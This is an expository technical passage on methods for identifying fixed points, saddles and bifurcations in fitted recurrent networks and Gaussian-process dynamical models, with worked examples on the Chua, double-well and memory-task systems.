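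Brändle and colleagues fitted a model with 25 units, six of them ReLUs, to voltage recordings from a cortical neuron. The fitted model has both a limit cycle, which corresponds to spiking, and a stable fixed point, so it can either fire repeatedly or stay at rest. They note that this kind of bistability is common in cortical neurons. The recorded neuron may also be bistable, which one could test by checking whether a brief pulse of current can permanently stop its firing.

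### Learning a large network and then reducing it

A network with fewer regions is easier to understand but often harder to train. Tamura and Tanaka therefore start with an almost-linear network that has more ReLUs than it needs, and then shrink it. They first work out a lower bound on its size. Each region holds at most one fixed point if I − F is invertible, so a network with Q fixed points inside its regions needs at least Q regions. This takes at least log₂Q ReLUs, rounded up, so a system with five fixed points needs at least three ReLUs.

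Their method has three stages:

1. Train a "parent" network with 20 units, ten of them ReLUs. Run it, record which regions it visits, and compute which regions contain real fixed points.
2. Replace a ReLU with a linear unit, which removes a border and merges the regions on either side. Reject any replacement that would merge two regions with different fixed points. Try every permitted combination of replacements, which typically takes about 0.2 seconds per parent.
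3. Copy the parent's weights into a reduced network and retrain it. The selected ReLUs become linear gradually, while the training encourages the network to follow the parent's states and keep the remaining ReLUs on or off at the same times.

The one-unit example shows why the second stage restricts which units can be made linear. With h = −1, the real fixed points at −2 and 2 lie on opposite sides of the only border. Making the unit linear gives z(t+1) = 1.5z(t) − 1, which keeps the fixed point at 2 but loses the one at −2. The reduced network needs retraining because even a permitted replacement changes the dynamics. A linear unit passes on negative values that a ReLU would set to zero.

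Tamura and Tanaka tested the method on four chaotic systems with known equations. Three are versions of the Chua system, whose trajectories wind around three, four or five centres, called scrolls. The fourth is the Dadras system, whose attractor has four wings. They trained 30 parents for each system. They counted a reduced network as a success if a long simulation of it visited the right number of regions with fixed points and the minimum number of regions overall. For the Dadras minimum they used six, the smallest number they had observed, rather than the theoretical bound of five.

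| System | True fixed points | Success, direct training | Success, reduced and retrained | Parents with a selected reduction | Fixed-point positions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 5 | 23% | 82% | 26 of 30 | 99% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 7 | 3% | 49% | 16 of 30 | 96% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 9 | 3% | 8% | 5 of 30 | 81% |
| Dadras | 5 | 0% | 15% | 8 of 30 | 22% |

Direct training means training small networks from scratch, and the table gives its result for the best low number of ReLUs tested. The new method's success rates are averages over all 30 parents, counting any parent that yielded no selected reduction as zero. Those parents account for most of the failures on the three harder systems. When a parent did yield a selected reduction, retraining succeeded more than 90% of the time for three and four scrolls, and about half the time for five scrolls and Dadras. The main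 difficulty is therefore often finding a parent that can shrink far enough.

Training the parents also takes time, so for three scrolls the higher success rate saved almost no computing time overall. The expected time to a first success was 105 hours, compared with 111 for a direct search that used the parents' fixed-point counts to choose its starting size. For four scrolls, the expected time was 94 hours with the new method and 331 with the direct search. For Dadras, the new method needed about 103 hours, while the direct search ran for 734 hours without success.

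Success depends heavily on which ReLUs are made linear. When Tamura and Tanaka kept the parents and the number of linearized units the same but chose different units, success fell from about 80% to 21% for three scrolls and from 71% to 14% for four. However, the selected reductions also had the fewest regions, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of keeping fixed points apart. Without guidance from the parent's internal states, making the units linear gradually rather than abruptly raised success for three scrolls from 14% to 74%.

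### The right number of fixed points in the wrong places

The success criterion covers the number of fixed points but not their positions, so Tamura and Tanaka checked those separately. They counted a true fixed point as recovered if the network had a matching one within a quarter of the smallest distance between any two true points. The last column of the table gives the results for all the retrained networks, including those that failed the success criterion.

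The Dadras networks did badly even before the reduction. Nearly all the networks trained directly with many ReLUs had the right number of fixed points, but on average they recovered only about 60% of the positions. The number is easier to get right than the positions because the trajectory only has to pass through a region that contains a fixed point, and it may never come close to the point itself.

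Computing the fixed points exactly does not correct errors in the learned weights. If the weights are slightly wrong, the result is the exact fixed point of a slightly wrong rule. The error in the fixed point can also be much larger than the error in the rule, just as an eigenvalue close to 1 magnifies the effect of the input in a looped network. In one dimension, if each step multiplies a displacement from the fixed point by a, a constant error e in the learned rule moves the fixed point by e/(1 − a). The data for these systems come at intervals of 0.01 time units, so a displacement that decays at a rate of 1 per time unit is multiplied by about 0.99 at each step. The error in the fixed point is then about a hundred times the error in a single step.

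If trajectories linger near a fixed point, misplacing it spoils the predictions over many steps, so training can correct the error. If they stay away, the data provide little information about its position, and the network has to extrapolate. This may be why the Dadras networks did so badly, although Tamura and Tanaka do not test this.

A network can put a fixed point in the right place but give it the wrong stability. The true systems are three-dimensional, so each of their fixed points has three eigenvalues, while each of the networks' has 20. The other 17 must all correspond to decay, or the network's fixed point will be unstable in directions that do not exist in the original system. When Tamura and Tanaka also required the right number of unstable directions, recovery was 99%, 96%, 79% and 18%, in the order of the table. Extra unstable directions were rare in the Chua networks but appeared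 at 12–14% of the correctly placed Dadras points.

The search causes none of these errors. A network with three ReLUs has only eight regions, so it is easy to check them all and find every fixed point the network has.

### Saddles that the memory task does not determine

Tamura and Tanaka also applied their method to two- and three-bit versions of Sussillo and Barak's memory task. A network succeeded if, with the input off, it had exactly four stable fixed points for two bits or eight for three bits, each with outputs within 0.3 of the intended values. Reducing and retraining raised the success rate from 48% to 92% for two bits with four ReLUs, and from 29% to 78% for three bits with six.

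Every successful network recovered the stable memory states by definition, so the saddles are more informative. Tamura and Tanaka use as a reference the grid of points whose output coordinates are all −1, 0 or 1, the arrangement that separate, symmetrical one-bit memories would have. This grid has four memory states and five saddles for two bits, and eight memory states and 19 saddles for three.

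| Reference saddles recovered | Reduced and retrained | Parents | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bits | 55% | 37% | 30% |
| Three bits | 41% | 28% | 24% |

Even the retrained networks had on average only about three of the five saddles and eight of the 19. Tamura and Tanaka solved the equations for every region, including those that no trajectory visited, so the networks really had no saddles at the other reference positions. The same conclusion would not follow for Sussillo and Barak's network, because the list of its fixed points is incomplete.

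A missing reference saddle is not necessarily a mistake, however. The true fixed points of the Chua system come from the equations the network is supposed to imitate, whereas the memory task specifies only the outputs. For example, a one-bit memory might rest at −1 and move to 0.8 when it receives a full pulse. A saddle anywhere between −1 and 0.8 would give the correct output. A half-strength pulse would move the state to −0.1, which is past a saddle at −0.5 but not past one at 0. A network with a saddle at −0.5 would therefore respond differently to the weaker pulse than one with a saddle at 0, but all the pulses in this task had full strength, so both could score perfectly.

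With more dimensions, the border between two memories is a surface made up of the states that converge on a saddle. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) describes how to trace this surface in a piecewise-linear network. In the saddle's region the surface is flat, and the eigenvectors of F with eigenvalues inside the unit circle determine it exactly. The algorithm samples points on this flat piece, runs the network backwards to carry them into neighbouring regions, fits the next piece of the surface through them and repeats. It assumes that the update rule is invertible, since otherwise the surface could consist of separate parts. In a memory network, the traced surface would show whether a push of any given size and direction would change the stored bits.

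Tamura and Tanaka's comparison of training methods gives further evidence that good outputs do not guarantee a particular arrangement of saddles. When they retrained the reduced networks on the memory task alone, the successful ones recovered 63% of the full grid for two bits and 49% for three. Training them also to match the parent's pattern of active ReLUs raised these figures to 83% and 62%, but gave the highest output error of the methods compared. Choosing the method with the lowest output error would therefore have recovered fewer of the reference fixed points.

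## A double-well process with fixed points built into the model

Calculating fixed points exactly avoids the errors of searching for them, but the results apply to only one fitted network. That network has a definite flow, and perhaps a fixed point, even in regions where the data hardly constrain it. A model that keeps a probability distribution over flow fields can show which parts of the flow the data constrain. Its fixed points are harder to determine, because each flow field in the distribution has its own.

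Bohner and Sahani (2018), in *Empirical fixed point bifurcation analysis*, avoided this by making the fixed points and their Jacobians parameters of a discrete-time model. Training adjusts them directly, so nobody has to search for them afterwards. Duncker, Bohner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning interpretable continuous-time models of latent stochastic dynamical systems*, extended the idea to continuous time and tested it on a double-well process, in which noise moves a state back and forth between two attractors.

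In both papers, the model stands in for another system, so its fixed points are hypotheses about that system's fixed points. But the systems are simulated, so the true fixed points are available for comparison.

### Distributions over functions

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. For any finite set of states, the function's values at those states have a joint Gaussian distribution. A GP needs only a mean function, which modellers often set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x'), which gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x'). The textbook by Rasmussen and Williams (2006), *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, uses the squared-exponential kernel as an example:

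k(x, x') = s² exp(−(x − x')²/2l²).

Here s is the typical size of the function's values, and the length l determines how quickly the function varies. The function's values at two points a distance l apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at 2l and 0.01 at 3l.

Learning the value of f at one state changes the distribution of f nearby. If f(0) = v, the mean at x becomes v·exp(−x²/2l²) and the variance becomes s²[1 − exp(−x²/l²)]. The variance is zero at x = 0, where we know the value, and has almost returned to s² by a distance of 3l. A GP is attractive as a model of a flow field mainly because its uncertainty rises again away from known values. A flow in several dimensions uses one GP for each coordinate of the velocity.

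An exact calculation with n observations requires inverting an n × n matrix, which takes time proportional to n³. The states are also latent, and their estimates keep changing during training. Inducing points help with both problems. They are a small number M of locations at which the model keeps a probability distribution over the values of f. The data influence the flow only through these values, and the kernel interpolates the flow between the locations. The computation time then grows with M³ and only linearly with the number of states at which the model evaluates the flow.

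*Variational Learning of Inducing Variables in Sparse Gaussian Processes* (Titsias, 2009) introduced a way to choose the locations so that the approximate posterior is as close as possible to the exact one. Duncker and colleagues instead keep the locations on a fixed grid. In the double-well test, they use only eight locations, spaced less than one unit apart.

### Writing a fixed point into the prior

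Bohner and Sahani describe a fixed point as a special inducing point whose value equals its location, F(s) = s. In continuous time, the value is zero. They also attach the Jacobian to the same location, which is possible because a GP's slopes and values are jointly Gaussian. A slope is the limit of the difference between two nearby values divided by the distance between their inputs, and differences of jointly Gaussian variables are Gaussian. *Fast Approximate Bayesian Computation for Estimating Parameters in Differential Equations* (2015) gives the covariances involving slopes, which are derivatives of the kernel.

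Suppose a one-dimensional flow has a fixed point at 0 with slope J. For the squared-exponential kernel, the covariances we need are:

- between f(x) and f(0): s² exp(−x²/2l²)
- between f(x) and f'(0): s²(x/l²) exp(−x²/2l²)
- between f(0) and f'(0): 0.

The variance of f(0) is s² and that of f'(0) is s²/l². Since f(0) and f'(0) are uncorrelated, each piece of information makes a separate contribution. It adds (covariance × observed value)/variance to the mean and subtracts covariance²/variance from the variance. The condition f(0) = 0 therefore adds nothing to the mean, and the slope adds all of it:

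mean of f(x) = Jx·exp(−x²/2l²)

variance of f(x) = s²[1 − exp(−x²/l²)(1 + x²/l²)].

The table evaluates these formulas with l = 1. The last column leaves out the slope and uses only f(0) = 0.

| x | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviation without the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44J | 0.16s | 0.47s |
| 1 | 0.61J | 0.51s | 0.80s |
| 3 | 0.03J | 1.00s | 1.00s |

At x = 0.5 the model's uncertainty is fairly low, mostly because the slope at the fixed point is known. Close to the fixed point, the standard deviation is about sx²/(√2·l²). It grows with the square of the distance because the value and the slope determine the linear approximation, so the uncertainty starts with the quadratic term. At x = 3 the fixed point has almost no influence, and the uncertainty is back to its prior level.

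That uncertainty is relative to s, however. The double-well flow is f(x) = 4x(1 − x²), so its slope at 0 is 4. With that slope, the formula predicts 1.76 at x = 0.5, where the true value is 1.5, and 0.13 at x = 3, where the true value is −96. Even with s = 10, the prediction at x = 3 is almost ten standard deviations from the true value. A wide uncertainty band shows that the model has little information about a region, but the true value can still lie outside the band.

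In D dimensions, each fixed point adds D zero velocities and D² Jacobian entries to the prior, so three fixed points in a two-dimensional flow add six zero velocities and twelve Jacobian entries. The kernel blends their effects, so the flow is approximately linear around each fixed point and flexible elsewhere.

### Learning when the state is hidden

In the model by Duncker and colleagues, the state follows a stochastic differential equation, and the outputs y are noisy measurements at times tᵢ that can be irregularly spaced:

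dx = f(x)dt + dw,  average of y(tᵢ) = g(Cx(tᵢ) + d).

The term dw is random noise that adds a variance of T to each coordinate over a time T. This noise keeps moving the state, so it never rests at a fixed point of f. C and d are the readout's weights and offsets, and g is a function chosen in advance, such as an exponential for the firing rates of neurons.

Neither the states nor the flow are known at the start, and each would be much easier to estimate from the other. The algorithm therefore alternates between them. It tries to raise a quantity called the free energy, a lower bound on the log probability that the model assigns to the data. Each round has three steps:

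1. Estimate the paths. The exact distribution over paths is intractable, so the algorithm approximates it with a linear system, dx = (−A(t)x + b(t))dt + dw, whose coefficients change over time. The state's distribution is then Gaussian at every moment. One pass forward in time computes its mean and covariance, and a pass backward uses later measurements to correct A and b.
2. Update the flow. With the paths held fixed, the free energy is quadratic in the mean inducing values and the Jacobians, so the best values solve a set of linear equations. This step also updates the readout.
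3. Adjust the kernel's parameters, the locations of the fixed points and their noise terms. No such formula exists for these, so an optimiser changes them gradually.

The free energy links the steps through a penalty of ½∫|f − f_q|²dt, averaged over the current uncertainty, where f_q is the drift of the approximating linear system. If the estimated paths drift right in some region while the flow f points left, changing either one can reduce the penalty. Regions that no path visits contribute nothing to the penalty.

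This learning method is variational, meaning it optimises an approximate posterior instead of computing the exact one. As Hu, Zoltowski and colleagues (2024) note in *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, such methods tend to underestimate the posterior variance. The uncertainty bands around the learned flow are therefore probably too narrow.

### Offering more fixed points than the system has

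The modeller has to decide how many fixed points to list before knowing how many there are. Both papers list more than they expect and let the training disable the surplus. For each listed location sᵢ, they replace the condition f(sᵢ) = 0 with

f(sᵢ) + αᵢε = 0,

where ε is a standard Gaussian variable and training chooses αᵢ. (In discrete time, the corresponding condition is that F(sᵢ) equals sᵢ up to noise.) A small α forces the flow to be nearly zero at the location, and a large α hardly constrains it.

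For a single point at 0, the noise changes the variance formula to

s²[1 − exp(−x²/l²)(s²/(s² + α²) + x²/l²)].

Duncker and colleagues start from α = 0.1. With that value and s = l = 1, the standard deviation at the listed location is 0.10. With α = 3 it is 0.95, almost the same as with no fixed point listed there.

A simplified case shows why training raises α for a point in the wrong place. Suppose we learn only the flow v at a listed location from the data. The model gives v a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, which increases with α. The probability density of v is highest when τ = |v|. If v is close to zero, the best α is small and the fixed point stays. If v is clearly nonzero, α grows until the condition no longer interferes with the fit. The optimiser may also move the location, so a misplaced point can move to a real fixed point before α grows large enough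 to remove its influence.

The noise term applies to the zero velocity at a fixed point but not to the Jacobian. Duncker and colleagues write that a point with a large α has essentially no effect on the model's predictions, but this is true only of the zero velocity. In the formula above, the term x²/l² remains however large α becomes, so the model still treats the slope at that location as exactly J. *Scalable Derivative Gaussian Processes via Exact Gradient Reduction* (2026) also describes an exact slope as a measurement with zero noise. Fixing the slope probably does little harm where data are plentiful, because training fits J to the local flow. Where data are few, it could make the model understate the uncertainty in how the flow changes from place to place.

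### Three wells' worth of points and one to spare

The double-well flow, f(x) = 4x(1 − x²), has three fixed points. Those at −1 and 1 are attractors with slope −8, and the one at 0 is unstable with slope 4. Without noise, a state would settle at the attractor on its side of zero. The random kicks occasionally push it across zero.

Duncker and colleagues simulated 20 trials. In each, they measured 15 outputs at 20 random times, with a noise variance of 0.25. They gave the model four fixed points and started every Jacobian at zero, so the model began with no information about stability. After training, three of the points matched the true ones in location and stability, and only the fourth had a large α.

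A flow that points inwards at both ends has an odd number of fixed points, by the counting rule from the three-bit network, so four could not be right. The result satisfies this rule even though the model does not enforce it, which is encouraging.

The test was easier than a real application because training started from the true readout weights and offsets and stayed close to them, so the model did not have to learn the coordinates of the latent state. It also had the right number of latent dimensions. The result shows that the method can find fixed points from sparse, indirect measurements when the relation between state and measurements is already known. With real recordings, errors in the readout would also distort the learned flow.

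### A simulated circuit with one attractor or two

A simulation of two interacting groups of neurons tested the pruning more severely. The activity of group k follows

xₖ' = −xₖ + σₖ(wₖ₁x₁ − wₖ₂x₂ − zₖ),

plus noise, where σₖ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Activity in the first group excites both groups, and activity in the second inhibits both. The model received only the spike times of 50 neurons over 25 trials. Duncker and colleagues again gave it the true readout, which they held constant this time.

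Solving the published equations for the first of two parameter sets gives attractors near (0.00, 0.11) and (1.00, 0.79), with a saddle near (0.52, 0.44). The second set gives one attractor near (0.48, 0.51), with eigenvalues of about −0.45 ± 1.7i, so the state spirals towards it. The model started with three listed fixed points in both cases.

It recovered the main features of both flows, which were two attractors with an unstable point between them in the first and a stable spiral in the second. The two extra points for the second flow either became more uncertain or moved to regions with little or no data.

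Disabling a surplus point is better than moving it to an empty region. If a listed point is several lengths l from any path, neither its location nor its α affects how well the model fits the data, so α can stay near its starting value of 0.1. The surplus point could then look as certain as a real one. Duncker and colleagues draw the density of visited states behind the learned flow, and a reader needs that plot as well as α to judge which fixed points the data support.

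They also fitted the model to the Van der Pol oscillator. It correctly identified one listed fixed point as unstable, and the learned flow had a limit cycle around that point. In the oscillator's equations, both eigenvalues there are exactly 15, on the border between spiralling outwards and moving away without rotating. A small error in the learned Jacobian could therefore produce either kind of motion. Instability is a safer conclusion than rotation because both eigenvalues are far from zero.

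### How noise can hide a bifurcation

Bohner and Sahani designed their version to detect bifurcations, which are changes in the number or stability of fixed points as an experimenter varies some control parameter. Their first test uses the map

x(t+1) = r·x(t) − x(t)³ + noise.

Without noise, 0 is always a fixed point, and the slope there is r. When r rises above 1, this point becomes unstable and two new fixed points appear at ±√(r − 1), where the slope is 3 − 2r. They are stable until r reaches 2. This is called a pitchfork bifurcation because a diagram of the fixed points against r looks like a fork.

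For each value of r, Bohner and Sahani simulated 32 trials of 20 steps, with a noise standard deviation of 0.2, and fitted a model with 16 inducing points and five listed fixed points. The learned points mostly matched the true ones in number, location and stability, but near the bifurcation the two outer points appeared only when r was somewhat above 1. Bohner and Sahani report that the model could not distinguish fixed points separated by about the size of the noise.

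The size of the steps helps explain this. Between 0 and the upper fixed point, the map moves the state outwards by (r − 1)x − x³, which is at most 2[(r − 1)/3]^(3/2). If every observed step started where this movement is largest, it would take about 1.08/(r − 1)³ steps to estimate the movement with a standard error of half its size.

| r | Outer fixed points | Largest outward movement per step | Steps needed |
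|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | ±0.22 | 0.004 | 8,640 |
| 1.15 | ±0.39 | 0.022 | 320 |
| 1.3 | ±0.55 | 0.063 | 40 |
| 1.75 | ±0.87 | 0.25 | 3 |

Each simulated dataset had about 640 steps, spread over the whole range of states. That is far too few to detect the outer points at r = 1.05, marginal at 1.15, and ample at 1.75.

Bohner and Sahani connect the shift with earlier findings that noise moves bifurcations in similar systems. Noise can change the long-run behaviour, since a state that keeps jumping between two weak attractors behaves much as if there were only one. But noise added in this way does not change the average next state, which is still rx − x³. A model of the average map should therefore place the bifurcation closer to r = 1 as the dataset grows. An experimenter who first sees two attractors at r = 1.2 should not conclude that the underlying map has only one fixed point at r = 1.1.

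Their other test simulates two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, with an external input as the control parameter. The model, fitted to 60 trajectories of 80 steps, recovered the number, location and stability of the fixed points as the input varied. At one input value the simulated circuit has a line attractor, which a finite list of fixed points cannot fully represent. The model can at best arrange several fixed points in a row, which Bohner and Sahani call a rudimentary approximation. They also say the method does not yet describe limit cycles adequately.

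### What the learned uncertainty leaves out

The model has a posterior distribution over the flow, but only a single best estimate of each fixed point's location and Jacobian. Its uncertainty about the flow is calculated as if these estimates were correct. With a small α, the band of uncertainty narrows almost to nothing at a listed fixed point, even if a fixed point some distance away would fit the data nearly as well. The band is narrow because of the condition built into the prior, so its narrowness is not evidence for the location. α does not represent uncertainty about the location either, because it measures how close the flow is to zero at one particular state.

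A rough calculation for the double well suggests that the location of the unstable point is about 5.4 times as uncertain as that of an attractor, a difference that a list of three best estimates does not show. Over a time T near some state, the flow moves the state by fT on average, while the random kicks add a standard deviation of √T, so the data determine f to within about 1/√T. Dividing this error by the slope of f gives the error in the location of the zero. In the long run, the state's density is proportional to exp(4x² − 2x⁴), so the state spends about 7.4 times as long near each attractor as near the unstable point. The slope at an attractor is also twice as steep, so the ratio of the errors is about 2 × √7.4, or 5.4. The calculation ignores measurement noise and the smoothing effect of the kernel, but it is clear that the unstable point is the less certain one.

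Refitting the model to different subsets of the trials and comparing the fixed-point locations could recover some of this information. It would also show whether training had stopped at a poor solution, since the result can depend on where the fixed points are initialized.

The learned flow may also contain fixed points that the modeller did not list. Hu and colleagues point out that the method is prone to this because the GP is so flexible. The prior requires the flow to be zero at the listed points but allows zeros elsewhere. Sometimes an extra zero is unavoidable. For example, if the modeller lists only the two attractors of the double well, any continuous flow that satisfies the conditions must cross zero between them.

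Unlisted fixed points are normal away from data and listed points. By a standard result, a one-dimensional function drawn from a zero-mean GP with a squared-exponential kernel of lengthscale l crosses zero once every πl units on average. With l = 1, a flow field drawn from the prior would have about two fixed points between x = 3 and x = 10, at locations that vary between draws, whereas the true double-well flow has none there.

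The mean flow can be misleading in these regions for a different reason. The mean of f returns to zero as the influence of the data fades, so in continuous time the average flow nearly stops. A search that accepts slow points could then find many of them where the model has no information. In discrete time, however, a mean of zero for F sends the state to the origin at the next step. Bohner and Sahani mention as an advantage that this keeps trajectories from escaping, but it also comes from the choice of mean and not from the data.

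Hu and colleagues avoid relying on the mean alone by computing the posterior probability that the flow at each state is slower than a threshold. Rosinski, Feng and colleagues (2026) still use the original prior in *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems*. They combine it with a different way of relating latent states to recordings, and still optimise the fixed points and Jacobians.

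### Building the linearisation into a recurrent network

Fixed points can be part of the training of an RNN as well. The joint training by Smith and colleagues, which reduced the errors of linear approximations in the earlier memory and integration tasks, uses a model they call a Jacobian switching linear dynamical system. An ordinary switching linear system approximates a nonlinear flow by jumping between a fixed number of linear rules. In this version, a small "expansion network" E looks at the current state a(t−1) and returns a point e around which to linearise the RNN:

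a(t) − e = J_rec(e)(a(t−1) − e) + J_inp(e)u(t),  e = E(a(t−1)).

This form of the equation is for tasks whose reference input is zero. Training penalises the RNN's and the linear system's errors on the task, any difference between their states, and |e − F(e)|², the squared distance that the RNN would move the expansion point e in one step. This last penalty pushes e towards a fixed or slow point. Smith and colleagues gave it a weight of 100, compared with weights of 1 to 3 for the task errors.

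Both approaches produce fixed points during training, but the GP model learns each Jacobian as a separate set of parameters, while the switching model derives its Jacobians from the RNN's own weights. The GP model also requires the modeller to limit the number of points. The switching model's expansion network can return a different point for every state, so it can trace out a whole line attractor, which a finite list cannot. However, the switching model has no posterior distribution over the flow and offers no way to tell which expansion points depend on data and which are extrapolation. Smith and colleagues say that it is not easy to make probabilistic.

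That matters less when the RNN is itself the object of study, but then the penalties can change the network being studied. On the three-bit task, joint training replaced the usual attractors and saddles with eight marginally stable points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. At an eigenvalue of 0.975, a displacement would still have 53% of its original size at the end of a 25-step trial, so these points could hold a memory for long enough without attracting strongly. When Smith and colleagues started joint training from the weights of an ordinary trained network, its arrangement of attractors and saddles also changed into the marginally stable one.

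The effect of the joint training depended on the task. On the task with two noisy inputs, the network had essentially the same line attractors with or without it.

Smith and colleagues also applied the method to an RNN model of 202 neurons recorded while a monkey made reaching movements. The expansion points varied slightly, but the eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every time step in every trial, so a single linear system described the learned dynamics for all 108 types of reach. A version trained without the extra penalties had a similar fixed-point structure, so the penalties probably did not create this simplicity. These results do not establish whether the monkey's motor cortex is equally simple. Because the model has no distribution over flows, we cannot tell from it how many other dynamics would have fitted the same recordings.

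## Two opposing rotations and a fixed point that the data do not support

Duncker and colleagues built fixed points into the prior. In 2024, Hu and colleagues instead left them out of the prior and used the posterior after training to find where the flow is probably zero. They tested this method on a flow made of two rotations, one clockwise and one counterclockwise, that merge smoothly along the line x₁ = 0.

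Hu and colleagues simulated 30 trials of 2.5 seconds each, generated spikes from 50 neurons that depended on the hidden two-dimensional state, and fitted three models to the spikes: a GP with the squared-exponential kernel, an older switching model, and their proposed Gaussian process switching linear dynamical system (gpSLDS). The GP with the squared-exponential kernel placed an extra fixed point outside the region the trajectories visited. The older switching model located the border and the fixed points less accurately than the gpSLDS, which put its high-probability fixed points close to the true ones.

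### Jumping between linear rules

The older model is the recurrent switching linear dynamical system, or rSLDS. It has several linear rules, and at each step a hidden label s selects one of them:

x(t) = A_s x(t−1) + b_s + noise.

The probability of each label depends on the previous label and on the current state. The dependence on the state makes the model "recurrent". *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) gives the example of a bouncing ball, where contact triggers a change of rule. In effect, the rSLDS divides the state space into regions with straight borders. Its rules need not agree where two regions meet, unlike those of the piecewise-linear networks described earlier.

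A simplified version of the two rotations shows the problem this causes. Suppose the state turns clockwise around (1, 0) on the right and counterclockwise around (−1, 0) on the left:

right: x₁' = x₂, x₂' = 1 − x₁  
left: x₁' = −x₂, x₂' = 1 + x₁.

On the border at (0, −2), the right-hand rule gives a velocity of (−2, 1) and the left-hand rule gives (2, 1). Each rule pushes the state into the other's region, so a simulated path zigzags along the border. If the rules merge smoothly and have equal weight at the border, the velocity there is (0, 1) and the path goes straight up. Hu and colleagues saw a similar artefact in their test, where paths simulated from the fitted rSLDS kept alternating between its two linear systems near x₁ = 0, although the true velocity changes smoothly there.

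Merging the rules also moves the fixed points. If the right-hand rule has weight 1/(1 + e^(−2x₁)), the fixed points are at (±1.20, 0) rather than at the rotation centres, (±1, 0). A reader who took the fixed points from the separate linear rules would misplace them even if both rules were exactly right.

The usual methods for fitting an rSLDS to spikes estimate a single A and b for each rule, so they provide no posterior distribution over the flow.

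### A kernel for smoothly joined linear flows

The gpSLDS builds the merging into the kernel of a GP. Suppose each coordinate of the flow is a weighted sum of random linear functions,

f(x) = Σ πⱼ(x) gⱼ(x),

where the weights πⱼ(x) are positive and add up to 1 at every state. If the functions gⱼ are independent, the covariance between f(x) and f(x') is

k(x, x') = Σ πⱼ(x) πⱼ(x') [(x − cⱼ)ᵀM(x' − cⱼ) + σ₀²].

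Hu and colleagues use this kernel. The bracket is the covariance of a random linear function. The matrix M sets the typical size of the function's slopes, and the function's variance is smallest, at σ₀², when x = cⱼ. The weights come from a logistic regression on the state, and the parameter τ sets the width of the borders.

The weights also control how far the data's influence extends. In the simplified example, Σ πⱼ(x)πⱼ(x') is only 0.005 for states at x₁ = 3 and x₁ = −3, so measuring the flow at one gives almost no information about the flow at the other. For two states deep inside the same region, the sum is close to 1, and the flow at both follows the same linear function however far apart they are.

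The two GPs therefore extrapolate differently. With a squared-exponential kernel, the mean flow returns to zero away from the data. In the gpSLDS, the fitted linear rule continues to the edge of its region, and far from the data its standard deviation grows roughly in proportion to the distance.

This assumption suits two rotations that are linear on either side of a border. Hu and colleagues also gave the model the correct number of regions and latent dimensions. Their test shows how much the right assumption helps when data are limited, but not that the gpSLDS would extrapolate well for other flows. In the double-well process from the previous section, the exact linearization at the attractor x = 1 would predict a velocity of −16 at x = 3, where the true velocity is −96.

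Learning the borders required a change to the training algorithm. Duncker and colleagues' method alternates between updating the inducing values and updating the kernel's parameters. With this kernel, a small shift in a border changes the prior so much that the current inducing values no longer fit it, and training gets stuck. Hu and colleagues instead recompute the best inducing values for every candidate setting of the kernel's parameters. In five fits with each method, the new method consistently located the border more accurately.

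Borders can also be curved. In another simulation by Hu and colleagues, the state spirals outwards inside a circle of radius 2 and inwards outside it, which produces a limit cycle near the circle. When the logistic regression included squared coordinates, the gpSLDS recovered the circular border. Its posterior variance was low where the trajectories spent most of their time, including along the border, and high where they rarely or never went.

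### The probability that a state is slow

To find fixed points in the posterior, Hu and colleagues calculate, for each state on a grid, the probability that every coordinate of the velocity is close to zero:

P(slow at x) = Π P(|fₖ(x)| < ε).

The product is over the latent dimensions k, and multiplying is valid because the coordinates of the flow are independent under the approximate posterior. The table gives the result in two dimensions for ε = 0.1.

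| Mean velocity | Standard deviation of each coordinate | P(slow) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| (0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| (0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.006 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.05 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |

A plot of the mean flow would show the state at rest in each of the first four rows. When the standard deviation is 0.05, the state is probably nearly at rest. When it is 1.0, the data do not determine how fast the state moves or in which direction. A mean flow of zero far from the data is therefore not evidence that the state is at rest there.

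A low P(slow) can mean that the state is almost certainly moving, as in the last row, or that the velocity is unknown, as in the row above it. A map of P(slow) looks blank in both cases, so a reader also needs a map of the standard deviation to tell them apart.

The choice of ε matters too. If the prior gave each coordinate a standard deviation of only 0.05, every state would score 0.91 before the model was fitted to any data. Calculating the same probability under the prior is an easy check for this. ε also has to suit the length of a trial, like the cut-offs in numerical searches, because a coordinate moving at 0.1 per second can drift by 0.25 in 2.5 seconds.

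Finally, P(slow) describes a single state, so it can be low everywhere even when the flow certainly has a fixed point. For example, the one-dimensional flow f(x) = −(x − m) always has exactly one fixed point, at m. If m is known only to within a standard deviation of 0.5, P(slow) with ε = 0.1 is at most 0.16 at any state.

### When the uncertainty gives no warning

A spurious fixed point may not always have a large standard deviation. Hu and colleagues mapped the fixed points of the standard GP in the same way as those of the gpSLDS, so P(slow) apparently did not rule out the superfluous one.

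For example, suppose the true flow is f(x) = e^(−x), which slows as x increases but never reaches zero. The data determine only its value and slope at x = 0, which are 1 and −1. With a squared-exponential kernel, the posterior mean is (1 − x)exp(−x²/2l²), which has a fixed point at x = 1, where the true flow is 0.37. The lengthscale l determines whether the model flags this point as doubtful. The table assumes a prior standard deviation of 1 and ε = 0.1.

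| Lengthscale | Standard deviation at x = 1 | P(slow) at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.81 |

With a lengthscale of l = 3, the true velocity is almost five standard deviations from the mean, and the nonexistent fixed point looks well supported. Training fits the lengthscale to the region the trajectories visited, and the flow may be less smooth elsewhere. The density of visited states is again a useful check because it does not depend on the kernel's assumptions about unvisited regions.

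### How uncertain the location is

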